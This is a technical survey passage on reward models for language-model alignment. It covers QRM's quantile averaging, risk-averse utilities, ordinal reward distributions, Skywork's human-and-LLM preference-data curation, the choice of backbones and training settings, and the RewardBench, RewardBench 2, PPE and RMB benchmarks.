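QRM averages the attributes' quantiles, which does not generally produce a mixture distribution, although Dorka calls the result one. Suppose a response is certain to score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, and the two attributes have equal weights. Every safety quantile is 0 and every helpfulness quantile is 1, so every final quantile is 0.5, a score with zero probability for either attribute. A mixture would put half the probability at 0 and half at 1.

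The final distribution can have two peaks if the individual attributes' distributions do. If the safety and helpfulness ratings each split evenly between 0 and 1, so do the final quantiles. If the splits come at different quantile levels, say 0.3 for one attribute and 0.7 for the other, the average has three steps, at 0, 0.5 and 1. Using the formula amounts to assuming that a judge who is harsh on safety is always equally harsh on helpfulness.

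The claim that QRM can show conflicting preferences therefore holds for disagreement about a single attribute, subject to the doubts above about where the spread comes from. It does not hold for conflict between attributes, such as when one group of users cares about safety and another about helpfulness. The final distribution loses that information, although the separate attribute quantiles still contain it. The score is unaffected because both methods give the same expected value, which is 0.5 in the example.

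### What the extra predictions add to accuracy

Dorka reports RewardBench scores of 91.2 for QRM, 90.8 for ArmoRM and 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model whose backbone they share. The last score includes an older group of test sets that the other two leave out, which makes it slightly too low for a fair comparison. On the four categories common to all three models, the Bradley–Terry model averages 84.7.

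| Model | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone's Bradley–Terry head | 84.7 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| ArmoRM | 90.8 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| QRM | 91.2 | 97.2 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 98.0 |

The 0.4-point gap between QRM and ArmoRM is smaller than the benchmark's standard error, which is about half a point at this accuracy. Dorka suspects that QRM handles conflicting labels better. But QRM's score is no more flexible than ArmoRM's, because for any given prompt, averaging linear predictions is equivalent to using a single linear head.

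The gain of more than six points over the backbone's own head is too large to be chance, but predicting attributes may not explain all of it. The new layers also learned from the rating datasets and from ten preference datasets, including 80,000 pairs about steps in maths solutions and 50,000 about code. Neither paper retrains a plain linear head on the same preference pairs, which would separate the effect of the data from the effect of the design.

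In a fairer comparison using NVIDIA's matched data, a model that predicted all five attributes scored 92.4 on RewardBench, slightly below the 93.0 of the model that predicted helpfulness alone. Wang and colleagues add that a model with one output avoids conflicts between attributes and needs no weights to combine them.

ArmoRM's advantage also shrinks or reverses on other tests. On seven benchmarks that Skywork compiled, it averaged 67.4, against 67.1 for OffsetBias, a Bradley–Terry model of the same size. On RM-Bench, which tests subtler differences, ArmoRM scored 69.3 and OffsetBias 71.3.

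### Penalising responses that some judges might hate

Dorka argues that the main benefit of a distribution lies in what developers can do with it. A chatbot's occasional terrible answer may matter more than a small improvement in its average one. The expected value ignores this, so Dorka replaces it with a risk-averse utility,

$$U=\mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-\lambda r}\big],$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on low rewards. With $\lambda=1$, a response that has an even chance of a reward of 0 or 1 has a utility of

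$$-\frac{e^{0}+e^{-1}}{2}\approx-0.684.$$

A response with a guaranteed reward of 0.5 has a utility of $-e^{-0.5}\approx-0.607$, which is higher than the gamble's expected utility, although their expected rewards are equal. The gamble has the same expected utility as a guaranteed reward of 0.38. With $\lambda=5$, that equivalent reward falls to 0.14.

QRM's method of combining attributes limits this protection. The response that is certain to be unsafe and certain to be helpful is treated as a certain 0.5, so it gets the better utility, $-0.607$, whereas a true mixture would give it $-0.684$. The utility penalises uncertainty about an attribute but not a known conflict between two attributes.

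Dorka tested this idea by training two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with reinforcement learning on a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. One copy maximised QRM's expected reward, and the other maximised the risk-averse utility. The risk-averse copy ended with higher values at the five lowest quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.25, and about the same expected reward.

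Dorka concludes that the risk-averse policy gives fewer extremely poor responses. But QRM supplied both the training signal and the measurements, so the experiment mainly shows that training raised the quantities it was designed to raise. The policy may have learned to give responses whose low quantiles QRM overestimates. Human ratings of the worst responses from each policy would be better evidence.

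### QRM models built on Skywork

By October 2024, a newer model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, had a RewardBench score of 93.1 in a table from Skywork, the same as Skywork's own model of that size. Dorka then built QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 and QRM-Gemma-2-27B directly on Skywork reward models. These versions use five attributes instead of 19, all from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, and predict 19 quantiles for each. Dorka trained their gating networks on Skywork's cleaned preference pairs.

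Skywork had already trained the backbones on those pairs, so the HelpSteer2 ratings are the main new information. The gain is correspondingly small, with QRM-Gemma-2-27B scoring 94.4 on RewardBench and its Skywork backbone 94.3 with the original head. The difference was larger on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor where a model must pick the one correct response out of four in most categories. QRM scored 76.7 and the Skywork model 75.3. QRM was better at spotting off-topic answers, 95.4 to 91.7, and slightly worse on safety, 95.8 to 96.9. The overall lead of 1.4 points could be chance, because three of the six equally weighted categories have fewer than 200 prompts each.

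These results conflict with the previous section's average of 65.0 for QRM-Gemma on seven benchmarks, about six points below the Skywork original. A software fault may partly explain the conflict. Sanderland, a user of the model-sharing site, reported in *flash_attention_2* getting only 84.5% on a cleaned copy of RewardBench, and a score of 4.24 for a response that had scored 5.19 in Dorka's run. QRM's code was meant to remove a duplicate of the token that marks the beginning of the text, but it also removed the token when there was only one. Dorka fixed the fault. It would help explain Liu and colleagues' low average if they ran the model before the fix.

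### A distribution over ratings from 1 to 9

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (ICLR 2026) gets a distribution more simply, using the language model's usual output layer without attributes, a gating network or a scoring head. It takes the model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the next token and rescales them to add up to one. The score is the average rating under those probabilities.

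The model can learn this distribution from preference pairs alone. If $p_c(s)$ and $p_r(s)$ are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected responses get rating $s$, the probability that the chosen response wins is

$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sum_{s=1}^{9}p_c(s)\sum_{t=1}^{s-1}p_r(t),$$

and the loss is its negative logarithm. Unlike the final step in QRM, this calculation keeps separate peaks separate. Suppose response A has a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of an 8, while response B is certain to get a 5. A wins 40% of the time, yet its average is 5.6, so the final score ranks it above B. Reducing the distribution to its average discards the fact that most judges would prefer B.

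However, pairwise comparisons alone don't determine the distribution of scores. If six out of ten judges prefer A to B, perhaps all ten would give B a 5, while six would give A an 8 and the others would give it a 4. The same labels would result if all ten gave A a 5, while six gave B a 4 and the others gave it an 8. Comparisons with more responses could narrow this down, but a split distribution is weak evidence that judges disagree about that response.

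Replacing this loss with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter backbone lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points on each benchmark. This comparison is better evidence for predicting a distribution than QRM's small lead over ArmoRM. In a test on role-playing conversations, the new loss averaged 64.3, compared with 63.5 for the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and 64.2 for the margin version, which is a stronger baseline.

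Extra labels can give the ratings a fixed meaning. In another method, annotators mark responses as bad, normal or good, and the model learns to place them in the ranges 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. Of 200 responses that experts had picked as clearly good or clearly bad, the good ones mostly scored in the top range and the bad ones in the bottom range. A developer could then set one threshold for all prompts, which isn't possible with ordinary Bradley–Terry scores. Adding the labels lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9, perhaps because most of them came from AI with only simple human correction, but the model improved on tests with verifiable answers.

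### How much attribute scores explain

A developer can learn more from attribute scores than from a single number. If ArmoRM scores one response above another, the developer can multiply the difference in each attribute's score by its weight to see which attributes decided the result. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give the example of a score that is 60% due to length and 40% due to helpfulness, which would reveal a bias and suggest how to correct it. The attribute scores can also serve as training goals. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained a small Llama model on combinations of two ArmoRM attributes and then measured it on five, three of which were not used in training.

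The names of the attributes suggest that the model measures more than it does. ArmoRM's honesty score is a prediction of how GPT-4 would rate a response for honesty. The model computes it as a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers in a hidden state, and neither the sum nor the hidden state explains why the prediction is high. A response that merely resembles honest ones may get the same score.

The weights are also hard to interpret, because the gating network learns whatever weights best predict preferences and many of the attributes overlap. If two attributes always have the same value, weights of 0.7 and 0.1 produce the same score as 0.4 and 0.4. A reader might conclude from the first pair that one attribute matters seven times as much as the other, although both pairs predict preferences equally well.

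*reward-lens* examined the backbones for effects of this difference in design. In a Skywork model, the score difference between two responses reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, this point came earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair, which the paper attributes to the gating network. The two backbones were also trained differently, so the design may not be the only cause. Knowing where a preference forms also doesn't explain which features of the responses produce it.

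Wang and colleagues call attribute models "somewhat interpretable", which seems right. In the oranges problem, such a model might score the wrong answer lower on correctness than the right one. A reader would then know what kind of fault to look for, but not that the response had left Tom out when dividing the oranges.

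## Choosing preference data, a base model and training settings

Changing the training data can affect a benchmark average much more than changing the scoring head, the loss or the predicted outputs. Skywork released an eight-billion-parameter model in 2024 and another in 2025, both with a Llama 3.1 backbone and the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. They differ mainly in their preference pairs, and the 2024 model averages 69.1 on seven benchmarks while the 2025 model averages 85.8.

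### From 378,000 pairs to 80,000

For the 2024 models, Liu and colleagues started with about 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets. HelpSteer2 is NVIDIA's set of human-rated responses. OffsetBias pairs good answers with fluent ones that contain specific errors. WildGuardMix contains harmful and harmless requests, with both refusals and compliant answers. The other four datasets come from Magpie, a method that has a chat model write the requests as well as the responses. The model is given only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it writes a plausible request to follow.

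ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 attributes, scored five responses to each Magpie request. Each preference pair uses the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one.

| Dataset | Pairs kept | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | People |
| Magpie Ultra (Llama 3.1 405B) | 27,785 | ArmoRM |
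| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1 70B) | 29,682 | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3 70B) | 2,030 | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Air (Llama 3 8B) | 42 | ArmoRM |

ArmoRM supplied 73% of the labels in Skywork's training data, and people supplied only 17%. Skywork's eight-billion-parameter model still scored 92.5 on RewardBench, against 90.8 for ArmoRM, which is the same size. One possible reason is that the best and worst of five responses usually differ enough in quality for even an imperfect judge to rank them correctly.

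Magpie made up 93% of the original pairs, so most of the pairs removed came from it. Liu and colleagues ranked the pairs by the average of their two ArmoRM scores. They kept the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else. This rule favours pairs in which both responses are good, regardless of the gap between their scores. A pair with scores of 0.18 and 0.14 ranks the same as one with 0.20 and 0.12.

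Liu and colleagues also corrected the scores by hand. ArmoRM often rated responses from the eight-billion-parameter Llama above those from the 70-billion-parameter ones, which they attributed to bias in ArmoRM. They subtracted 0.1 from every Magpie Air score and 0.05 from every score in the older Pro set. This helps explain why only 42 of about 98,000 Air pairs were selected. They did not search for the best correction size and do not claim that the selection rule is optimal.

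The training mixture contains far more mathematics than creative writing. Mathematics makes up 49.8% of the selected Magpie pairs, or 36% of the whole set, and creative writing makes up 1.3% of the Magpie pairs.

Liu and colleagues filtered the safety pairs separately. In these pairs, the better response refuses a harmful request, such as one for bomb-making instructions, or answers a harmless one, such as one for a cake recipe. An early reward model, trained without WildGuardMix, already ordered most of the straightforward pairs correctly, so the team dropped those and tried the adversarial pairs, whose prompts are deliberately hard to judge. Training on all the adversarial pairs harmed general performance more than it improved safety. Keeping only the adversarial pairs that the early model already ordered correctly improved safety with almost no loss of general performance.

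This result is odd because the Bradley–Terry loss produces the largest gradients on pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. The pairs the model got wrong may have included more labelling errors, but Liu and colleagues don't test this.

### Better sources mattered more than filtering

To test the selected set, Liu and colleagues trained the same two backbones on three collections. One was a widely used mixture of 700,000 pairs from other sources. The RewardBench scores were:

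| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 from the other mixture | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| 378,000, before selection | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| 80,000, after selection | 92.5 | 93.8 |

The smallest dataset gave the best scores, and the paper concludes that quality matters more than quantity. In the table, switching to Skywork's seven sources added 4.5 points for Gemma and 4.9 for Llama. Selecting among the pairs from those sources added 1.2 and 0.7, and 0.7 is about the smallest gap that RewardBench can distinguish from chance. Selection mainly reduced the compute needed for training without losing accuracy. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the models trained on 700,000 pairs used that mixture's own training recipe. The scores also date from before Skywork removed 4,957 pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench.

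Most of Gemma's improvement was in Chat Hard, RewardBench's category of misleading pairs, where the score rose from 71.7 to 91.4. OffsetBias contains such pairs, so the new sources may have suited the benchmark particularly well. A 2025 result supports this. Liu and colleagues trained another model on the 700,000 pairs, and it averaged 68.7 across seven benchmarks. The eight-billion-parameter Skywork model trained on the cleaned 80,000 pairs averaged 69.1. The comparison is rough because they don't name the base model, but the smaller dataset's lead was only 0.4 points on this average, compared with about six on RewardBench.

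The same experiment covered about 40 open datasets. The best single dataset averaged 69.4, while all of them combined averaged only 68.9. OffsetBias alone averaged 57.9, although it had been a useful part of Skywork's mixture. A dataset of 100,000 human votes from a public chatbot contest averaged 61.7 overall but had the highest score of all, 69.4, on a benchmark of human votes. A narrow dataset with a low average can therefore still be useful if it supplies something that a mixture lacks.

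### How people and language models labelled 40 million pairs

For the 2025 models, Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of the pairs, a language model wrote the prompt, the responses or both. Information seeking made up 40% of the pairs and coding 33%, while mathematics fell to 7.5%. The team put pairs that already had human labels into a pool for careful checking and left the rest for automatic filtering.

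Language models first wrote notes on each pair in the pool: its task category, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities the user would want, and a guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators read the notes and chose the better response. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues call these human-checked labels "gold" and labels produced by language models "silver".

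The work went through eight rounds, starting from the cleaned 2024 pairs. In each round, the team trained a Bradley–Terry model on the silver pairs and kept the version that ordered the most gold pairs correctly. For each gold pair, they calculated $p$, the probability that this model gave to the human choice. They then retrieved $k$ similar pairs from the unchecked pool, where

$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5,\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5.\end{cases}$$

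The brackets mean rounding up. At $p=0.3$ the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, so $k=8$. At $p=0.8$ it ranks the pair correctly with some confidence, and $8\times0.2=1.6$ rounds up to 2. The number of new pairs jumps at $p=0.5$, from four when the model only just gets the order right to eight when it only just gets it wrong. New labels therefore concentrate on the kinds of prompt that the model handles badly.

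The search measures similarity using the conversation and the notes, but not the two candidate responses. If the model misses an arithmetic error in one response, the search finds other arithmetic problems, but not necessarily other responses with errors. The notes help only to the extent that they describe why one response is preferred.

Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs. Each prompt included up to eight similar gold pairs as examples, with the order of the two responses shuffled. Each model judged the pair several times, and the team combined the votes within each model and then across models. The team then added the newly labelled pairs to the silver set for the next round of training.

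After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs and moved on to the remaining tens of millions, which no person labelled. One filter kept a pair if the best reward model so far agreed with its original label, and sent the others to the language models. Another used a separate reward model trained only on the human-checked pairs. A label passed if that model and either the language models or the best reward model agreed with it. 26 million pairs passed and 14 million failed.

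Choosing training data with a reward model could reinforce that model's mistakes, so Liu and colleagues asked people to judge samples of the filtered pairs. They agreed with 86% of the labels that the two models together had kept and 92% of those the models had reversed. When Skywork's 2024 Gemma model was the filter, people agreed with 72% of the kept labels and 61% of the reversed ones. The newer filter is clearly better, but if 86% holds for the whole set, about 3.6 million of the 26 million pairs still have a label that people would reject.

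### Testing the parts of the pipeline

Rerunning all eight rounds for every variation would have taken too long, so each experiment covers only part of the process. The longest one used an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. It gives these averages over six benchmarks:

| Treatment of the labels | Start | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without people | 71.0 | 74.2 |
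| Filtered without people, rejected labels reversed | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million pairs with their original labels left the model no better than the starting one. More data helped only after filtering.

Reversing the rejected labels added four points with human guidance and almost nothing without it, probably because people agreed with 92% of the guided reversals but only about 60% of the unguided ones. At 60% agreement, the reversals introduce about two errors for every three they correct. Skywork also trained an experimental model on all 40 million pairs, about a third of them with reversed labels, according to Liu and colleagues. It averaged 88.6 on the seven benchmarks, 2.8 points above the standard version.

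Two shorter experiments looked at a single round. In one, filtering with language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points, and filtering with human labels raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar gold examples was worth 0.9 points. The other varied what the annotators had to work with:

| Human labelling | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | – |
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
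| With the language models' notes | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| With notes, search engine and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each method labelled a different sample of pairs. Before the relabelling, models trained on the three samples had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may be due to chance, but the jump to 3.2 is probably real.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, human annotators helped when they could look things up and question strong language models. Those who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the data very little, so the results support a narrower claim than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that human labelling is crucial. The automatic labellers were also at a disadvantage, because several were weaker than the models available to the annotators and many could not search the web. Liu and colleagues could not afford automatic labelling on this scale with the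 newest reasoning models, so the gain of 0.1 points is a poor guide to what current models could do alone.

Agreement with the gold labels followed a similar pattern. On objective questions, people without tools matched the gold labels 81% of the time, language models alone 75%, and language models with retrieved gold examples 93%. On subjective questions, the figures were 76%, 63% and 84%. But the people who produced the gold labels had used language models and the same written guidelines, so the comparison favors any method that imitates this procedure.

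### What careful labels cost

Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, together labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. They produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, well below the paper's upper limit of 500,000. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

A smaller project might not need 26 million pairs. In a training run on the early 16-million-pair version, an eight-billion-parameter model overtook the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM after seeing 1.8% of the data, or about 290,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues use this result to plan a $50,000 project, assuming $0.50 for a gold label, $0.05 for a silver one and $0.01 for an automatically filtered pair. They suggest spending $25,000 on 50,000 gold labels and the rest on 500,000 silver labels and several million filtered pairs. This plan exceeds the budget, because the silver labels would use up the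 remaining $25,000 and leave nothing for the filtered pairs. Buying only 290,000 pairs, with 50,000 gold and 240,000 silver labels, would cost $37,000. Those pairs might still be worse than Skywork's 290,000, which went through the whole pipeline.

### Pairs that selection leaves out

These methods favour pairs with a clear answer. Liu and colleagues prioritised objective and uncontroversial choices and discarded a pair if the annotator could not decide. They estimate that about three quarters of the collection is objective and about the same share has low controversy. They accept that this selection may leave out minority preferences. In experiments they describe as preliminary, training on pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach the model irrelevant cues such as formatting.

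A filter meant to remove unclear pairs can easily also remove pairs with a small but decisive difference. In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a related reward model for images and text, trained partly on the 2024 Skywork pairs. They used a preliminary reward model to find pairs with nearly equal scores and had GPT-4o rewrite the chosen response to make the contrast clearer. If two solutions differed only in one wrong step, the preliminary model might well have scored them almost the same, and the rewriting could have replaced a useful training example with an easy one.

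The 2025 text pipeline avoids the worst of this by sending disputed pairs to the language models, but the labels still don't record how two responses differ. Liu and colleagues call this a basic flaw in current preference data. Late in the project, they came to think that language models should describe the difference in each pair so that annotators could start with the most informative pairs, but doing this for millions of pairs would have cost too much.

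### Choosing the backbone

The same preference data can produce quite different reward models depending on the base model. On the curated 2025 mixture, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 85.8, Gemma-2-9B 82.8, Qwen3-8B 79.3 and Qwen2.5-7B 75.4, a range of ten points among models of similar size. Size doesn't reliably predict performance among smaller models either, since a Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters reached 76.3 and an older Gemma 2 model with two billion reached 74.0.

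Malik and colleagues ran more systematic tests for RewardBench 2, training 120 reward models with different starting models, data and settings. They compared raw language models, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further as assistants. The assistant versions were much better starting points. With the same data, a reward model trained from the raw 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 64.9, while one trained from its official assistant version scored 72.8. For a similar Qwen 2.5 model, the scores were 68.2 and 73.3. Moving from the 8-billion to the 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant added only 3.3 points, although the team tried more settings for the smaller model.

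A base model's particular skills also carry over. Reward models built on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen assistant, which is strong at mathematics, scored up to 71.6 on mathematics, compared with 69.9 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The base model can also introduce bias. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models ranked text from its own backbone's family somewhat higher than the other groups did, whichever preference data it was trained on. A reward model used to compare several language models is therefore likely to be slightly biased towards models from its backbone's family.

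### Combining datasets

Malik and colleagues also trained each backbone on Skywork's set of about 80,000 preference pairs, on the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 mixture of 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and on both together. Tulu 3 is also the name of the institute's assistant models, which it built on Llama 3.1. The table gives the best RewardBench 2 score for each combination of backbone and data.

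| Backbone | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after imitation training | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B assistant | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B assistant | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

Skywork's smaller set did better than Tulu's on every backbone, but combining the two did better still, and using only part of either made the results worse. Liu and colleagues gained nothing by pooling 40 collections, but these two sets made up for each other's weaknesses, so less data is not always better. On the Llama backbone, training on Tulu data gave scores of 75.4 for factual accuracy and 76.2 for spotting off-topic answers, while Skywork data gave 62.5 and 92.3. The combined set gave 74.3 and 90.7, close to the better score on each.

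Qwen's narrow lead over Llama on the combined data depends on one RewardBench 2 category, which has 102 questions with several equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. Qwen scored 87.6 on these questions and Llama scored 76.4. On the other five categories, Llama averaged 72.1 and Qwen 70.4.

### Learning rate and passes through the data

Malik and colleagues compared the usual single pass through the data, or epoch, with two and three epochs at several learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. The Tulu backbone here is the version after imitation training.

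| Backbone and data | Learning rate | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, Tulu data | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu, Tulu data | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu, Tulu data | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu, Skywork data | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen, Tulu data | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

Two passes were best in four of the five cases, but the gain in the last two rows is small enough to be due to chance. A third pass never helped. At the highest learning rate, each additional pass lowered the score, which is consistent with the model memorising its training pairs. A learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ beat both alternatives at every number of passes, so a developer with a limited budget should probably choose the learning rate before testing a second pass.

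### Settings to start from

Skywork's papers give most of the settings needed to train a similar model. The batch size is the number of pairs used in each update.

| Setting | 2024 models | 2025 development runs | 2025 final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $2\times10^{-6}$ (8B), $1\times10^{-6}$ (27B) | $1\times10^{-6}$ (8B), $4\times10^{-6}$ (other sizes) | $3\times10^{-6}$ |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine decay | Linear decay | Constant |
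| Batch size | 128 | 256 | 10,240 |
| Passes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum length | Not stated | 16,384 tokens | 16,384 tokens |

The 2024 models also used the AdamW optimiser with a weight decay of 0.001. The paper mentions no change from a single pass over the data for the final 2025 runs. The large batch didn't change accuracy but reduced the compute used by about 35% on a cluster of 64 H800 GPUs.

A batch size of 10,240 pairs suits only a very large dataset. One pass through 26 million pairs gives about 2,500 updates, but one pass through 80,000 would give only eight, far too few at such a low learning rate. The 2024 settings are a better starting point for the smaller dataset because they give about 1,280 updates over two passes.

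People should run the finished model in a way that matches its training. For its 2025 models, Skywork advises keeping inputs within 16,384 tokens and leaving system prompts out of the chat template.

### What is public, and newer data

Skywork did not release its strongest models from 2024. After it filtered its data further, to 66,000 pairs, and restored 20,000 it had discarded earlier, its 27-billion-parameter model scored 96.8 on RewardBench. Liu and colleagues held the model back because they could not tell whether the higher score reflected a better reward signal or overfitting to the benchmark.

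The 2025 models are public, and Malik and colleagues list the eight-billion-parameter version first on RewardBench 2, with a score of 84.1. The paper that introduces them does not announce a release of the 40 million pairs, though it describes licence and attribution files for them. Anyone repeating the pipeline would most need the gold labels, because the silver labels and the final filters both depend on them. The evidence for each step comes from Skywork's own experiments. The version of the paper presented at ICLR 2026, *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, describes the same 40 million pairs and models of the same sizes.

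*HelpSteer3-Preference* provides more than 40,000 human-labelled samples under an open licence, covering science, coding and several languages. Reward models trained on it reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, which tests correctness on difficult questions. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, it scored 70.4% on RM-Bench and 62.7% on JudgeBench. The backbone and training settings probably account for much of that gap, so a dataset's published score is hard to interpret without knowing them.

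## Measuring accuracy on standard benchmarks

Many of the scores in the previous sections come from RewardBench, the first public benchmark for reward models. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced it because people disagreed so often about which response was better in the test sets from earlier RLHF projects that accuracy could not rise much above 60% to 70%. RewardBench uses pairs with a clearer reason for the preference, such as a bug or a false statement in the rejected response, so a perfect reward model could in principle score 100%.

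### How RewardBench works

RewardBench consists of 2,985 preference pairs. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one, whether the difference is 0.01 or 10. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

The pairs fall into four categories. Chat has 358 pairs, most of which compare a strong chatbot's answer with a weaker one's. Chat Hard has 456, and in many of them the rejected response is a fluent answer to a slightly different prompt. The 740 Safety pairs test whether the model prefers a refusal when a request is dangerous and an answer when it only sounds dangerous. Reasoning has 447 pairs about mathematics and 984 about code, and the rejected responses in both sets contain errors.

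The overall score is the average of the four category scores, and mathematics and code count equally within Reasoning. Pairs therefore have very different weights. Ranking one more Chat pair correctly raises the overall score by 0.07 points, while one more code pair raises it by only 0.013. Lambert and colleagues also included a fifth category of older test sets at half weight. Later tables leave it out, which is why ArmoRM scores 89.0 in their paper and 90.8 elsewhere.

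Scores on *RewardBench* rose quickly. When the Allen Institute for AI announced the benchmark in early 2024, Starling-RM-34B ranked first with a score of about 81. INF-ORM reached 95.1 that December. At that level the benchmark is close to saturation, meaning the best models score too near the maximum for it to tell them apart.

### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 in 2025 as a harder replacement. It has 1,865 prompts, and in five of its six domains the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Most other benchmarks reuse prompts from well-known tests, which may already be in a model's training data.

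| Domain | Prompts | Correct response | How the team checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Has no factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an exact rule, such as avoiding the letter u | Program, then by hand |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the right answer | Majority vote among models, then by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Declines the request, fully or in part | GPT-4o with written rules, then by hand |
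| Focus | 495 | Answers the question in the prompt | Wrong responses answer an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several right answers | By hand |

The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. Ties has its own scoring rule because its prompts, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers. Part of the Ties score depends on whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If red scores 5, green 4 and brown 3.5, the order is correct, but the gap of 0.5 is smaller than the spread of 1.

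Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the format, because a model must score the correct response above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that gets 95% of pairs right would beat all three $0.95^3\approx86\%$ of the time if its errors were independent. Errors probably cluster on difficult prompts, which would make the drop due to format smaller. INF-ORM fell from 95.1 to 76.5, so at least half of its drop must come from harder questions.

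The new benchmark is also less precise. When small and large domains are weighted equally, INF-ORM's score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, compared with less than half a point on RewardBench. The scores of two unrelated models therefore need to differ by about three points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

### PPE and RMB

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The second contains 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, and each prompt comes with 32 responses from one language model. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. The wrong responses contain mistakes that language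 models made on their own, whereas RewardBench's code pairs use deliberately inserted bugs.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts real user requests into 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. Its more than 18,000 preference pairs are based on GPT-4's ratings of responses from 14 language models. It also has best-of-N lists, in which the reward model must score one good response above every weaker one. In a sample of pairs, people agreed with GPT-4's labels 75% of the time on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness. A reward model whose accuracy on pairs is well above these rates may be matching GPT-4's preferences more closely than people's.

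### Overall scores

The results in the table come from Liu and colleagues' 2025 comparison and from Malik and colleagues, except RM-R1's RewardBench 2 score, which comes from *Skill-RM* (2026). The last six models are generative judges. LMUnit checks a response against written criteria.

| Model | Date | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | September 2024 | 92.5 | 73.1 |
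| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | September 2024 | 93.8 | 75.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | December 2024 | 95.1 | 76.5 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | By mid-2025 | 94.4 | 76.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2025 | 96.4 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 86.7 | 64.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 84.2 | 64.7 |
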